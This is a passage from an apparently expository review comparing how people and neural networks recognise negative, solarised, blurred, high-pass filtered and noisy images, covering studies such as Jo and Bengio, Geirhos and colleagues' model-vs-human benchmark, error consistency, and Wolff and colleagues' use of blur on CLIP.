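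Other rows of the table suggest how large this problem is. Swapping the colour channels also gives many things a false colour, yet it lowered accuracy by only 3.2 points. Removing colour, which makes questions about hue hard or impossible to answer, lowered accuracy by the same amount. If wrong or missing hues explain about 3 of the 10 points, most of the loss must come from reversed lightness. This estimate is rough because inversion makes more answers false than a channel swap does. A swap leaves black, white and grey unchanged, whereas inversion turns a white dog black and can make day look like night.

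Solarisation, another alteration in the benchmark, resembles a partial negative because it inverts only the pixels brighter than some threshold. At the mildest setting, which affects values above 200 on a scale from 0 to 255, it lowered MMBench accuracy by 5.6 points. At the strongest, the loss ranged from 8.5 points for the Molmo2 models to 12.9 for InternVL3.5. These results are not a graded test of negation, because solarisation also destroys information. It turns black print on white paper into black on black by inverting only the paper, whereas full inversion keeps the print legible.

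Saxena and colleagues do not report testing people on the altered pictures. People would probably answer most MMBench questions correctly in negative, but perhaps not those that depend on faces, such as how the people in a picture are related. Without human scores and an answer key checked for the negatives, the 10.1-point drop is an upper estimate of how much the models' recognition worsened.

The loss is still much smaller than in 2017. The improvement cannot be reliably quantified, because choosing among a few written answers is a different task from classifying an image as one of 43 signs, and the models can answer many questions without the image. Their broader training is a likely reason for the smaller loss, since training on a varied set of negatives helped the networks of 2018. Saxena and colleagues did not vary the training, so their results cannot confirm this.

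### Networks and negative faces

Faces would be the most informative case, because people find them so hard to recognize in negative. The experiment by Jeon and colleagues comes close to testing this. Four people and four marmosets had to decide whether a briefly flashed grey head was human or macaque. The heads varied in pose, size, lighting and background, and a third of them were negatives. The researchers gave the same task to ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, and VGG-Face, trained to identify people from photographs. They did this by training a simple classifier on the networks' outputs.

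People were right 91 per cent of the time and marmosets 78 per cent, after a small correction for lapses of attention. ResNet-50 scored 59 per cent and VGG-Face 57 per cent, and guessing would give 50. VGG-Face scores almost 99 per cent on ordinary photographs of faces, and ResNet-50 had scored 92.5 per cent on a similar task with objects.

Jeon and colleagues give these network scores for all the pictures together, so the effect of negation on them is unknown. But negation cannot be the main reason for the failure, because even if ResNet-50 had guessed on the negatives, its average of 59 per cent would imply a score of only about 64 per cent on the other pictures. The networks evidently struggled with heads that had no skin texture or colouring, whatever their polarity. Measuring the effect of negation on a face network would require starting with faces that the network recognises well in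 positive and scoring the two polarities separately.

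## Neural networks tested on Fourier-filtered images

CNNs classify new photographs very well but fail on adversarial examples, which contain imperceptible changes. In 2017, Jo and Bengio suspected that CNNs do both because they rely on surface statistics shared by training and test images. This was plausible because earlier researchers had predicted from image statistics alone whether a scene contained a certain object.

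To test the idea, Jo and Bengio needed a way of altering every picture in a collection. They required three things of it:

1. People recognise the objects almost as well as before.
2. The altered pictures have clearly different image statistics.
3. The network's accuracy differs by a non-trivial amount between normal and altered pictures.

The difference in accuracy results from the test rather than the alteration itself, because an experimenter who keeps only the alterations that networks fail on is bound to find that networks fail. This selection is acceptable if the aim is to find one harmless alteration that makes a network fail, but the size of the difference is then weak evidence of how networks handle harmless alterations in general.

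### A disc and a random mask

Jo and Bengio used CIFAR-10 and a set of house-number photographs with the same image size. They left out MNIST because filtering made its digits very hard to recognise.

Their low-pass filter keeps frequencies up to 11 cycles per image for CIFAR-10 and 4.25 for house numbers. That is 377 of the 1,024 frequency components for CIFAR-10 and only 61 for house numbers. If the inverse-square law holds, the CIFAR-10 filter still keeps about four fifths of the contrast power.

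The other filter deletes each component with a probability of one in ten, whether it is coarse or fine. Jo and Bengio drew one random mask for each colour channel and applied the same masks to every picture, so the same components are missing from the training and test sets. Because the channels have different masks, a component can be missing from red but present in green, which sometimes distorts the colours.

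### The errors

Jo and Bengio trained separate networks on normal, low-pass and randomly filtered pictures, and another on all three kinds together. They tested each network on all three kinds. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test pictures that the 200-layer network misclassified.

| Training pictures | Normal | Low-pass | Randomly filtered | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5.22 | 23.37 | 11.26 | 18.15 |
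| Low-pass | 6.35 | 7.07 | 17.09 | 10.74 |
| Randomly filtered | 6.47 | 34.19 | 5.90 | 28.29 |
| All three | 5.37 | 7.25 | 6.30 | 1.88 |

The network trained on normal pictures made four and a half times as many errors on low-pass pictures as on normal ones. Little of this increase comes from missing information, because a network trained on low-pass pictures got only 7.07 per cent of them wrong. About 16 points of the 18-point increase in error rate therefore come from the mismatch between training and test. The comparison between the two networks serves a similar purpose to the ideal observer in Gold and colleagues' experiments, although a trained network gives only a lower bound on the information in the pictures.

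The gaps were smaller for house numbers. The network trained on normal pictures misclassified 1.88 per cent of normal ones, 8.31 per cent of low-pass ones and 2.42 per cent of randomly filtered ones. Its largest gap was 6.43 points, and the largest for any training set was 7.89. But low-pass filtering multiplied its errors by 4.4, almost the same factor as for CIFAR-10. The severe filter had also removed useful detail. Even a network trained on low-pass house numbers got 4.90 per cent of them wrong, so only about half of the 6.43 points can be attributed to the mismatch between training and test images.

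Depth made almost no difference. After normal training, the gap for CIFAR-10 was 20.21 points with 92 layers and 18.15 with 200. For house numbers, it was 6.46 points with 92 layers and 6.43 with 200. Jo and Bengio report a single random starting point for their networks, so a difference of a point or two may be chance.

### Surface statistics or concepts?

Jo and Bengio concluded that deep CNNs tend to learn surface statistics rather than abstract concepts. The networks' errors on Fourier-filtered images show that accuracy can depend heavily on the frequency content of the training images, but they are much weaker evidence that the networks lack abstract concepts.

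The failure runs mostly in one direction. Networks trained on filtered pictures did nearly as well on normal pictures as the network trained on normal pictures, with errors of 6.35 and 6.47 per cent against 5.22. This counts against the idea that a network simply ties its answers to the power spectrum of its training set, because restoring the missing frequencies should then have hurt its accuracy too. More likely, a network trained on low-pass pictures never learns to use fine detail and can mostly ignore it when it appears, while a network trained on sharp pictures comes to depend on fine detail and does worse without it. If so, the gap measures which frequencies a network uses, but not whether it uses them to work out an object's shape or for something more superficial.

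Jo and Bengio instead interpret the same transfer as a sign that the filtered pictures are perceptually close to the normal ones. But a network's success is weak evidence about human viewers, and their only other check on recognisability was to look at samples. The pictures are tiny even before filtering, and if people also misclassified many more of them afterwards, part of the 18-point gap would not be specific to machines.

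Jo and Bengio called a direct comparison with people unfair because people have more experience of blurred images. People often see blurred things, at a distance or through a dirty window, while a network trained on sharp photographs has seen few. This difference would remain even if people scored perfectly. When Jo and Bengio trained on all three kinds of picture, no error rate exceeded 7.25 per cent, and the error rate on normal pictures rose by only 0.15 points. The network's design therefore did not make the earlier failures inevitable.

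They replied that mixed training had probably taught the network only a superficial robustness to these particular filters. They compared it to adversarial training, where training a network on adversarial examples helps against the kinds of attack used in training but does not make it immune to others. They suggested that a new alteration might open a new gap.

The reply is partly convincing, because Jo and Bengio's mixed training set contained exactly the filters used in the test, down to the same random mask. But their argument also weakens their original conclusion. If succeeding on filtered pictures after mixed training doesn't prove that a network has concepts, then failing on them before that training is only weak evidence that it lacks them. Their argument still leaves a testable prediction, that training on some alterations will do little to help a network recognize pictures altered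 in other ways.

### Why practice with noise can hurt

Training a network on one kind of altered image can make it worse at recognizing another. For example, researchers had noticed that networks trained on noisy pictures got better at noisy pictures but worse at foggy ones. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) looked for the cause using a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with 15 kinds of corruption, each at five strengths. The table gives the percentage of pictures classified correctly after three kinds of training. "Noise" means random variation added to every pixel, and AutoAugment is a learned mixture of many image transformations.

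| Test pictures | Normal training | Noise | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3 | 93.7 | 96.9 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 78.3 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 79.1 | 88.4 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 94.6 |
| Contrast change | 82.3 | 57.0 | 95.3 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3 | 82.9 | 86.1 |

This is probably because the added noise, which is equally strong at all frequencies, swamps a photograph's weak fine detail but leaves the broad areas of light and dark mostly readable. A network trained on such pictures learns to rely less on fine detail and more on the coarse pattern. Fog and changes of contrast mainly affect the coarse pattern, so the network relies on what they distort and makes less use of the fine detail that would have helped.

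Yin and colleagues tested how networks respond to different frequencies by adding one wave at a time to the test images. The normally trained network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Training on noise made errors much less common with high-frequency waves and slightly more common with the very lowest. When the researchers confined random noise to the lowest frequencies, the normally trained network made less than half as many errors as the noise-trained one.

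Yin and colleagues trained a network on images with added random noise whose strength at each frequency matched that of fog, and this made the network worse at recognising foggy images. In the thickest fog, accuracy fell from 74.3 to 46.3 per cent, even though the network had become more tolerant of low-frequency waves. They suggest that networks can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because natural images have so much of their strength at low frequencies. Another possible reason is that fog and the matched noise look quite different, despite having the same strength at each frequency.

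### Does practice carry over?

In an appendix, Yin and colleagues also report a nearly direct test of Jo and Bengio's prediction. For each of 13 corruptions, they trained a network on the other 12 and tested it on the one left out. These networks were more accurate than a normally trained one on 12 of the 13 corruptions. Accuracy rose from 56.8 to 85.0 per cent for frosted-glass blur and from 54.3 to 90.2 per cent for impulse noise. It fell only for brightness changes, by less than a percentage point.

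Much of this benefit probably came from training on similar corruptions, since the set includes several blurs and several kinds of noise. Performance on fog, which doesn't obviously resemble any of the others, improved by only 0.6 points. Performance on contrast changes improved by 8 points, however, and AutoAugment improved it even more, although Yin and colleagues had removed its contrast and brightness operations. AutoAugment improved accuracy on every corruption except pixelation. Training on varied alterations evidently helps a network more than Jo and Bengio expected, though the network remains weaker than a normally trained one at some frequencies. Yin and colleagues doubt that training on altered pictures will be enough by itself.

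Adversarial training, which Jo and Bengio gave as an example of a superficial remedy, helped networks classify low-pass pictures. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, applied similar filters to Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 257 categories. They scored each network only on pictures that it had classified correctly before filtering. After low-pass filtering, a standard network still classified 15.8 per cent of these pictures correctly, and an adversarially trained one classified 71.1 per cent correctly without having trained on any filtered pictures. Lower accuracy on normal pictures does not explain the difference, because a standard network whose training stopped early scored only 14.5 per cent.

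On high-pass pictures, however, the adversarially trained network kept only 3.6 per cent of its correct answers, compared with 16.5 per cent for the standard network. Adversarial training had made it rely more on low frequencies, much as noise did in the experiments of Yin and colleagues. A benchmark with only low-pass pictures would have made it look far more robust than it was. The preference for low frequencies does not explain much of the protection against adversarial attacks, because Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) got only modest gains when they induced such a preference directly in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*.

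### Which frequencies networks use

Fine detail that people hardly see can predict an image's label well. Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on ImageNet photographs after extreme filtering. Accuracy was above 50 per cent on high-pass pictures in which people can make out almost nothing, and above 30 per cent on low-pass pictures reduced to blobs of colour. Training rewards networks for using such cues.

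Later work found that networks' recognition of some classes depends on very few frequencies. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, searched for the smallest useful set of frequencies for each class. Their program divides the frequency plane into patches, keeps a random 60 per cent of them, and measures how well the network still classifies pictures of that class. It repeats this many times, then takes the best selections and thins them again with smaller patches. After six rounds, about 5 per cent of the frequencies remain.

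For the class "window screen", one network recognised 66 per cent of the full pictures and 94 per cent of those reduced to this small set. That is an extreme case, and it needs some caution. A filter that turns every picture into a mesh would also produce a high score, so the network's answers to other objects filtered in the same way matter too. Still, Wang and colleagues found weaker forms of such dependence, which they call frequency shortcuts, in both CNNs and transformers. (A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and lets each patch draw on information from all the others.)

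These shortcuts sometimes helped. Networks did better on the classes that had them than on other classes when noise, blur or weather effects left much of the texture in place. The advantage disappeared for sketches, and networks did worse on the same classes in a set of cartoons, paintings and toys. A network's test results therefore depend on whether the test images preserve its shortcut, and Wang and colleagues want benchmarks to check for this.

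Networks do not always favour fine detail. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, studied tasks in which texture matters more than outline, such as classifying tissue samples, fabrics and ground surfaces. Their networks relied mostly on a few of the lowest frequencies, which carry features such as background shading. When the researchers removed these frequencies from both the training and the test pictures, accuracy on tissue samples rose from 84 to 88 per cent, and the largest gain on any task was about 10 per cent. The low frequencies had evidently kept the networks from using better information. On CIFAR-10, the network used a wider range of frequencies and the gain was only 0.6 per cent.

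When Şirin and colleagues shrank pictures of ground surfaces from 224 to 56 pixels across, the share of accuracy that depended on the lowest frequency component rose from 28 to 47 per cent. So results from the 32-pixel pictures used in 2017 may not carry over to larger ones.

Large networks trained on huge collections respond differently to the removal of low frequencies. In the same ground-surface task, Şirin and colleagues found that deleting the lowest frequencies slightly helped DINOv2, made little difference at first to the larger DINOv3, and sharply reduced the accuracy of CLIP, which learns by matching pictures with captions. The transformer design may contribute to a preference for low frequencies. *Beyond Compression* (2026) cites an argument that the step that combines information across image patches acts as a low-pass filter, weakening fine detail layer by layer. But all three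 networks are transformers, so that design alone can't explain why they differ.

### Blur as a remedy

Several groups have tried to make networks more like people by training them first on blurred images and then on sharp ones, mimicking the way an infant's sight develops. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) reports that this training makes networks more robust to image corruptions. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) reports that a similar method, from *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), also gives networks a competitive preference for shape over texture.

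Wolff and colleagues got a larger effect without retraining by blurring the pictures shown to a large version of CLIP. The blur halves the strength of waves at about 17 cycles per image, not far from the 11-cycle limit that Jo and Bengio used for CIFAR-10. On pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, blurring raised the share of answers that followed shape from 60 to 96 per cent, the same as for people. This share counts only answers that named one of the two objects. The network's errors also fell more often on the pictures that people got wrong. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement, the agreement between its errors and people's rose from 0.28 to 0.37, compared with 0.43 between two people.

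Blurring lowered the network's accuracy across the benchmark from 78 to 72 per cent, the same as the human average. This may explain part of the closer agreement, because two observers can agree fully about which pictures are hard only if they make about the same number of errors. The people also saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, too briefly to take in all its fine detail. Wolff and colleagues argue that blur helps because it gives the network roughly the information that reaches the visual cortex in that time. With longer viewing, a different filter might match people better.

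## People and networks tested on the same filtered images

People must be tested on filtered images to determine how far a network's accuracy loss on those images exceeds theirs. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) gave people and three CNNs the same task, using images altered in twelve ways, including low-pass and high-pass filtering. They collected 82,880 human answers.

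### A fifth of a second per picture

The pictures came from ImageNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Many are too specific for most people to tell apart, such as the more than 100 breeds of dog, so the researchers grouped some of the classes into 16 everyday categories, including dog, car, chair and airplane. Random guessing among the 16 would be correct 6.25 per cent of the time.

Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed immediately by a 200-millisecond mask of random noise. The viewer then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The mask was meant to make the comparison fairer by leaving little time for the brain's feedback connections to refine a first impression, as they may do with longer viewing. These networks process a picture in a single pass from the first layer to the last, without feedback.

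The networks were VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152, all trained on ImageNet. The researchers added up each network's probabilities for the ImageNet classes in each category and took the category with the highest total as its answer. The networks had an advantage because the test pictures came from ImageNet's training set, so they had already been trained on the unaltered versions.

Six students, one of whom co-wrote the paper, took part in the filtering experiments. Each judged 1,280 low-pass and 1,280 high-pass pictures, 160 at each of eight settings. People and networks saw pictures from the same pool, but each person saw a different random selection. That is enough to compare average accuracy, but not to tell whether people and networks fail on the same pictures.

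The low-pass filter was a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. The high-pass filter subtracted the blurred picture from the original. The researchers gave the width of the blur in pixels, which can be converted to spatial frequency. On a picture 224 pixels across, a blur of 7 pixels halves the strength of waves at about 6 cycles per image. Subtracting a blur of 0.7 pixels halves the strength of waves at about 60 cycles per image and weakens coarser waves even more.

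People did better than all three networks on both kinds of filtered picture, by a larger margin than on most other alterations. People and networks did about equally well on grey pictures and on pictures with reversed hues. When every picture had the same power spectrum, the networks did only slightly worse than people. This is evidence against the simplest version of Jo and Bengio's idea, which is that networks classify pictures largely by their power spectra.

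As the images got harder to recognise, people still spread their answers fairly evenly over the 16 categories, while the networks' outputs were increasingly concentrated in a few. In strong noise, ResNet-152 classified almost every image as "bottle".

### Training on one alteration, testing on another

Geirhos and colleagues also trained a smaller network, ResNet-50, from scratch on the 16 categories, using different alterations each time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at one setting of each alteration: a blur of 7 pixels for low-pass pictures, a blur of 0.7 pixels for high-pass ones, and strong random noise on low-contrast pictures.

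| | Grey, unfiltered | Low-pass | High-pass | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86.6 | 49.8 | 48.5 | 45.6 |
| Network trained on normal colour pictures | 87.8 | 21.1 | 18.9 | 6.2 |
| Network trained on low-pass pictures | 93.2 | 92.6 | 11.9 | 7.3 |
| Network trained on high-pass pictures | 86.2 | 11.7 | 78.4 | 9.0 |
| Network trained on noise | 9.8 | 20.6 | 6.6 | 80.3 |
| Network trained on eight kinds of picture, without this noise | 94.8 | 91.4 | 74.7 | 11.0 |

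Before filtering, people and the normally trained network were almost equally accurate on greyscale pictures. Each filter reduced people's accuracy above chance by a little under half, and the network's by more than four fifths.

After training on low-pass (blurred) pictures, the network recognised almost twice as many of them as people did. The pictures therefore contained a lot of information that people failed to use in a fifth of a second. But the network had trained on many pictures blurred at exactly the test settings, whereas people had about ten minutes of practice before each experiment.

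Training on one filter made the network worse at the other. After low-pass training it recognised 11.9 per cent of high-pass pictures, compared with 18.9 per cent after normal training, and high-pass training also lowered its score on low-pass pictures. This fits the evidence from noise and adversarial training that a network which learns to rely on one part of the spectrum makes less use of the rest.

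The failures with noise are harder to explain. Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, looks to people much like the noise in the table. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored only 10.2 per cent on the noise in the table. Adding seven more kinds of picture to the training set raised that to 11.0 per cent. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that training on altered pictures may not be enough to make networks generalise well.

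Yin and colleagues left impulse noise (essentially salt-and-pepper noise) out of training and still got a much better result. But their training set contained other kinds of noise, and their test was probably milder, since a normally trained network got more than half the pictures right. How far training carries over seems to depend on how similar and how severe the alterations are.

All these scores are now history, because the networks' designs date from 2014 to 2016.

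### Larger training sets

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021), by much of the same group, had better human data and many more networks than the 2018 study. The group tested 52 models on 17 sets of altered pictures and published the pictures, human answers and code as a benchmark called model-vs-human. Twelve of the sets use the alterations from 2018. The other five contain sketches, silhouettes, outlines, photographs repainted in the style of a painting, and pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another.

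The human data consist of 85,120 answers from 90 observers. Several people now saw each picture, four for each filtered one, so the researchers could compare errors picture by picture. They left out settings at which people averaged less than 20 per cent correct, because there is little point in comparing a network's errors with guesses. People reached 20 per cent with a blur of 10 pixels, which halves the strength of waves at about 4 cycles per image, but not with a blur of 15 pixels, which halves it at about 3. With high-pass pictures, they reached 20 per cent at the 60-cycle setting but not at the next one, about 76 cycles.

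The best models had caught up with people in average accuracy, and the size of the training set made the biggest difference. A standard ResNet-50 trained on about a million pictures scored 55.9 per cent across the benchmark, and a version trained on 940 million scored 67.7 per cent. People averaged 72 per cent, according to Wolff and colleagues. Noisy Student, a CNN trained on 300 million pictures, many of them labelled by another network, scored highest at 82.9 per cent.

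Other changes to training helped less:

- Adversarial training lowered average accuracy, from 54.5 per cent for its control network to 50.1 per cent for the most strongly trained one.
- Self-supervised training, in which a network learns from pictures without labels, made little difference in most cases.
- SimCLR, one of the self-supervised methods, did much better than the rest on noise, low contrast and high-pass pictures. Networks trained with labels did just as well when they practised on the same altered pictures, so the alterations caused the improvement.

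SimCLR was trained on images that had been cropped, mirrored, recoloured or blurred, but not on high-pass filtered or noisy ones. Training on some alterations therefore helped it with others, contrary to what the 2018 experiments suggested.

In a 2022 article for Machine Learning for Science, the researchers wrote that none of the most successful models was particularly realistic biologically. Large training sets had helped much more than learning methods inspired by biology.

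### Making the same mistakes

A network can match people's accuracy and still fail on different pictures than people do. Geirhos and colleagues measured this with error consistency, which is how much more often two observers are both right or both wrong on the same picture than their accuracies alone would produce.

Suppose a person and a network each classify 80 of 100 pictures correctly. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 64 pictures (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong on 4 (0.2 × 0.2), so they would agree on 68 by chance. Error consistency is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by the largest possible value of that difference:

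error consistency = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

| Pictures both get wrong | Pictures both get right | Agreement | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 68% | 0 |
| 12 | 72 | 84% | (0.84 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.5 |
| 20 | 80 | 100% | 1 |

The measure counts two wrong answers as agreement even when they differ, such as when a person mistakes a dog for a cat and the network mistakes it for a truck.

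A network that is much more accurate than people cannot score highly on error consistency with them. Suppose the network gets 95 of 100 pictures right and a person gets 80. Chance agreement is 77 per cent. Even if all five of the network's errors fall on pictures the person also got wrong, they agree on only 85, which gives an error consistency of about 0.35.

The table compares some of the models from 2021. The human figures are from Wolff and colleagues, and the human error consistency is the average over pairs of people.

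| Model | Training pictures | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1 million | 55.9% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50 | 940 million | 67.7% | 0.21 |
| ViT-L, a vision transformer | 1 million | 70.6% | 0.22 |
| ViT-L | 14 million | 73.3% | 0.21 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.17 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.28 |
| People | | 72% | 0.43 |

Training ResNet-50 on 940 times as many pictures raised its accuracy by 12 percentage points but left its error consistency almost unchanged. Noisy Student's low score may partly reflect its high accuracy. Accuracy cannot explain the difference between CLIP and ViT-L, which were about equally accurate.

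CLIP's training labels alone do not explain its better match with people. Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet relabelled with CLIP's answers, but this did not make the network more robust. Learning from captions, as CLIP does, was not enough either, since a ResNet-50 trained that way did poorly on most of the altered pictures. The researchers concluded that learning from captions works well in combination with a transformer.

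Low-pass and high-pass pictures gave opposite results. On five of the sets (low-pass pictures, sketches, silhouettes, outlines and pictures with conflicting shape and texture), people were generally more accurate than the models, and more accurate models made errors more like people's. On the other twelve, including high-pass pictures, the best models were more accurate than people, but the errors of more accurate models were no more like people's. This may be partly because accuracy limits error consistency. As models improve, those still less accurate than people have more room to agree with them than those already more accurate.

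Different models often failed on the same pictures. On outlines, ResNet-50 and VGG-16 had an error consistency of 0.68 despite their different designs. Between ResNet-50 and a network of the same design trained on repainted photographs, it was only 0.10. The difference was much smaller for silhouettes (0.71 against 0.67), but ResNet-50 was more consistent with VGG-16 on all five sets the researchers compared. They suggest that networks trained on the same pictures learn the same shortcuts, whatever their design.

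### Reversed colours but no negatives

The benchmark does not include a lightness negative. Its false-colour pictures, which Wolff and colleagues describe as colour inversion, reverse only hue. Geirhos and colleagues made them by converting each picture to a colour space with one luminance channel and two colour channels, then reversing the sign of the colour channels and leaving luminance unchanged. A dark red car turns dark bluish green, whereas in a photographic negative it would turn light cyan.

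In 2018, people and networks recognised these pictures about equally well, which is consistent with Kemp and colleagues' finding that reversing hue does not make faces harder to recognise. A good score on model-vs-human is therefore not evidence of how well a network recognises negatives.

### Blurring the network's input

By 2023, the model with the most human-like errors on the benchmark was Imagen, which generates pictures from text. Jaini and colleagues had turned it into a classifier and found an error consistency of 0.31. They suggested that learning to generate pictures, or the noise used in that training, might explain the result. Wolff and colleagues noticed that Imagen also shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels. A picture of that size cannot hold more than 32 cycles across its width, so shrinking acts as a low-pass filter.

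They tested this explanation in February 2026 by blurring or shrinking the pictures they gave to OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a large version of CLIP that doesn't generate pictures. In the table, shape bias is the share of answers that follow shape rather than texture.

| Model | Error consistency | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 0.43 | 0.96 | 72% |
| ViT-22B, a transformer with 22 billion parameters | 0.26 | 0.87 | 80% |
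| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 78% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 71% |
| OpenCLIP, pictures shrunk to 64 × 64 | 0.35 | 0.91 | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, blur of 2.5 pixels | 0.37 | 0.96 | 72% |
| OpenCLIP, learned filter | 0.38 | 0.95 | 73% |

Shrinking the pictures made OpenCLIP's errors more human-like than Imagen's, so the result gives no reason to think a network must learn to generate pictures to behave more like people. Without this filtering, models had made little progress in matching human errors. OpenCLIP was about 7 percentage points more accurate than the 2021 CLIP model, but its error consistency with people was the same. *Partial Success in Closing the Gap between Human and Machine Vision*, an undated project summary from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, still describes the gap in error consistency as high, despite the progress of large general-purpose models.

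Shape bias can be high even when a network misidentifies most of the pictures, because it counts only answers that match the shape or the texture. If a network names the shape in 90 of 1,000 pictures, the texture in 10 and an unrelated object in the other 900, its shape bias is 90 per cent. A strong blur also removes texture, so the test itself causes part of the rise in shape bias. Even an ordinary ResNet-101 reached 80 per cent with a blur of 3 pixels. Error consistency is better evidence because it rose only up to a certain amount of blur and then fell.

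Almost all the other models that Wolff and colleagues tested also became more human-like with some blur, including ResNet-101, Noisy Student and several sizes of OpenCLIP. High-pass filters had the opposite effect, sharply reducing accuracy and leaving error consistency low. The researchers also used a program to find the filter that gave the highest error consistency, and the result was again a low-pass filter. Its score of 0.38 is probably too high, because the program adjusted more than 12,000 values using fewer than 12,000 pictures, and the researchers tested the filter on the same pictures. They reduced the overfitting by forcing the filter to be smooth, and its score was barely higher than that of a plain blur.

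### Matching what people can see

Wolff and colleagues use human contrast sensitivity to explain the benefit of blur. A person's sensitivity at a given spatial frequency is the inverse of the lowest contrast at which they can see stripes of that frequency. People are most sensitive to medium frequencies when they can look for as long as they like. When the pattern is flashed briefly, their sensitivity shifts towards lower frequencies, or coarser patterns, so the eye and the early stages of vision act more like a low-pass filter.

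The researchers estimated contrast sensitivity for a 200-millisecond flash from measurements Kelly published in 1979. Among Gaussian blurs, one of about 2.5 pixels matched this estimate best and also gave the highest error consistency. This blur halves the strength of waves at about 6 cycles per degree of visual angle. Filtering with the sensitivity curve itself gave an error consistency of 0.365, about the same as the best blur.

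The match suggests this explanation but does not prove it. Kelly used moving and flickering stripes, so the researchers had to calculate the curve for a still picture that appears and vanishes. Their measure of fit also gave most weight to low frequencies, where natural images have most of their power, so a poor fit at high frequencies would barely affect the result. Contrast sensitivity describes how well people see barely visible patterns, and may not show how strongly they see easily visible detail.

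Some of the closer agreement may still come from OpenCLIP's lower accuracy. To show how accuracy limits error consistency, Wolff and colleagues calculated the highest value possible on the benchmark at each level of accuracy, by assuming that a model gets right the pictures people found easiest. This limit peaks at 0.674, when accuracy is 67 per cent, and falls towards zero as accuracy approaches 100 per cent. The peak is well above the 0.43 between two people because a model can follow the pattern common to several people, while each person also makes errors of their own.

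Matching human accuracy probably does not fully explain the improvement. Imagen, the 2021 CLIP model and the blurred OpenCLIP all scored between 71 and 72 per cent, but their error consistencies were 0.31, 0.28 and 0.37 respectively. ViT-L trained on a million pictures was about as accurate, but its error consistency was only 0.22. Averages can hide differences between alterations, but the comparison suggests that removing fine detail made the errors more human-like, independently of its effect on accuracy.

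If so, part of the difference the benchmark measured between people and networks came from the input. The networks received every pixel at full precision, while people saw each image for a fifth of a second and with the limits of human eyesight. This may help explain why the best models surpassed people on high-pass images, which keep only fine detail.

The networks of 2018 did much worse than people on heavily blurred pictures, and the normally trained network recognised fewer than half as many as people did. Finer input cannot explain this gap, because a picture that already has a blur of 7 pixels hardly changes with a further blur of 2.5 pixels. The two together equal a single blur of about 7.4 pixels, so people and networks received nearly the same coarse picture. The difference on these pictures must therefore lie in what the network had learned to use.

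Wolff and colleagues did not test whether a filter that keeps more fine detail would match people better after longer viewing, because people given more time would make so few errors that many would be lapses of attention or slips of the hand. They would also move their eyes around the picture, so the task would no longer measure recognition at a glance.

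## Noise in one frequency band at a time

Blurring or sharpening a picture shows how well people and networks recognize it without certain frequencies, but not which frequencies they rely on when all are present. Critical-band masking tests this by adding noise to an unfiltered picture, one frequency band at a time. Näsänen, and Vida and Maurer, had used such noise with faces. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) gave people and neural networks the same masking test.

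### From tones to letters

The method comes from research on hearing. Around 1940 Harvey Fletcher studied how well people detect a tone in noise centred on the tone's frequency. According to lecture notes from Appalachian State University, as the experimenter widens the band of noise while keeping its power at each frequency the same, the tone must at first get louder for listeners to hear it, but beyond a certain width the extra noise makes no difference. Fletcher concluded that the ear works like a row of overlapping band-pass filters and that a listener relies on the one centred near the tone, so noise outside that filter does not make the tone harder to hear.

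Solomon and Pelli (1994), in *The visual filter mediating letter identification*, applied this reasoning to sight. Vision scientists already believed that people detect striped patterns, or gratings, through parallel filters for different spatial frequencies. Reading a letter is a different task, because it requires choosing among many learned categories rather than just telling a pattern from a blank. Solomon and Pelli found that people use the same filter for both tasks, and called it a channel. Young and Smithson (2014), in *Critical band masking reveals the effects of optical distortions*, model the channel for letters one degree wide as a one-octave band centred on 3 cycles per letter, running from about 2.1 to 4.2.

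A printed letter contains useful information well outside that band. Solomon and Pelli's ideal observer used the low frequencies well, but people did not, so the channel's lower limit probably comes from human vision rather than from the letters.

The channel doesn't keep step with the size of the letter. *The role of spatial frequency channels in letter identification* (Majaj, Pelli and colleagues, 2002) relates it to stroke frequency, the average number of lines that a horizontal cut through a letter crosses, divided by the letter's width. With both frequencies measured per degree of visual angle, the rule is:

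channel frequency / 10 = (stroke frequency / 10)^(2/3)

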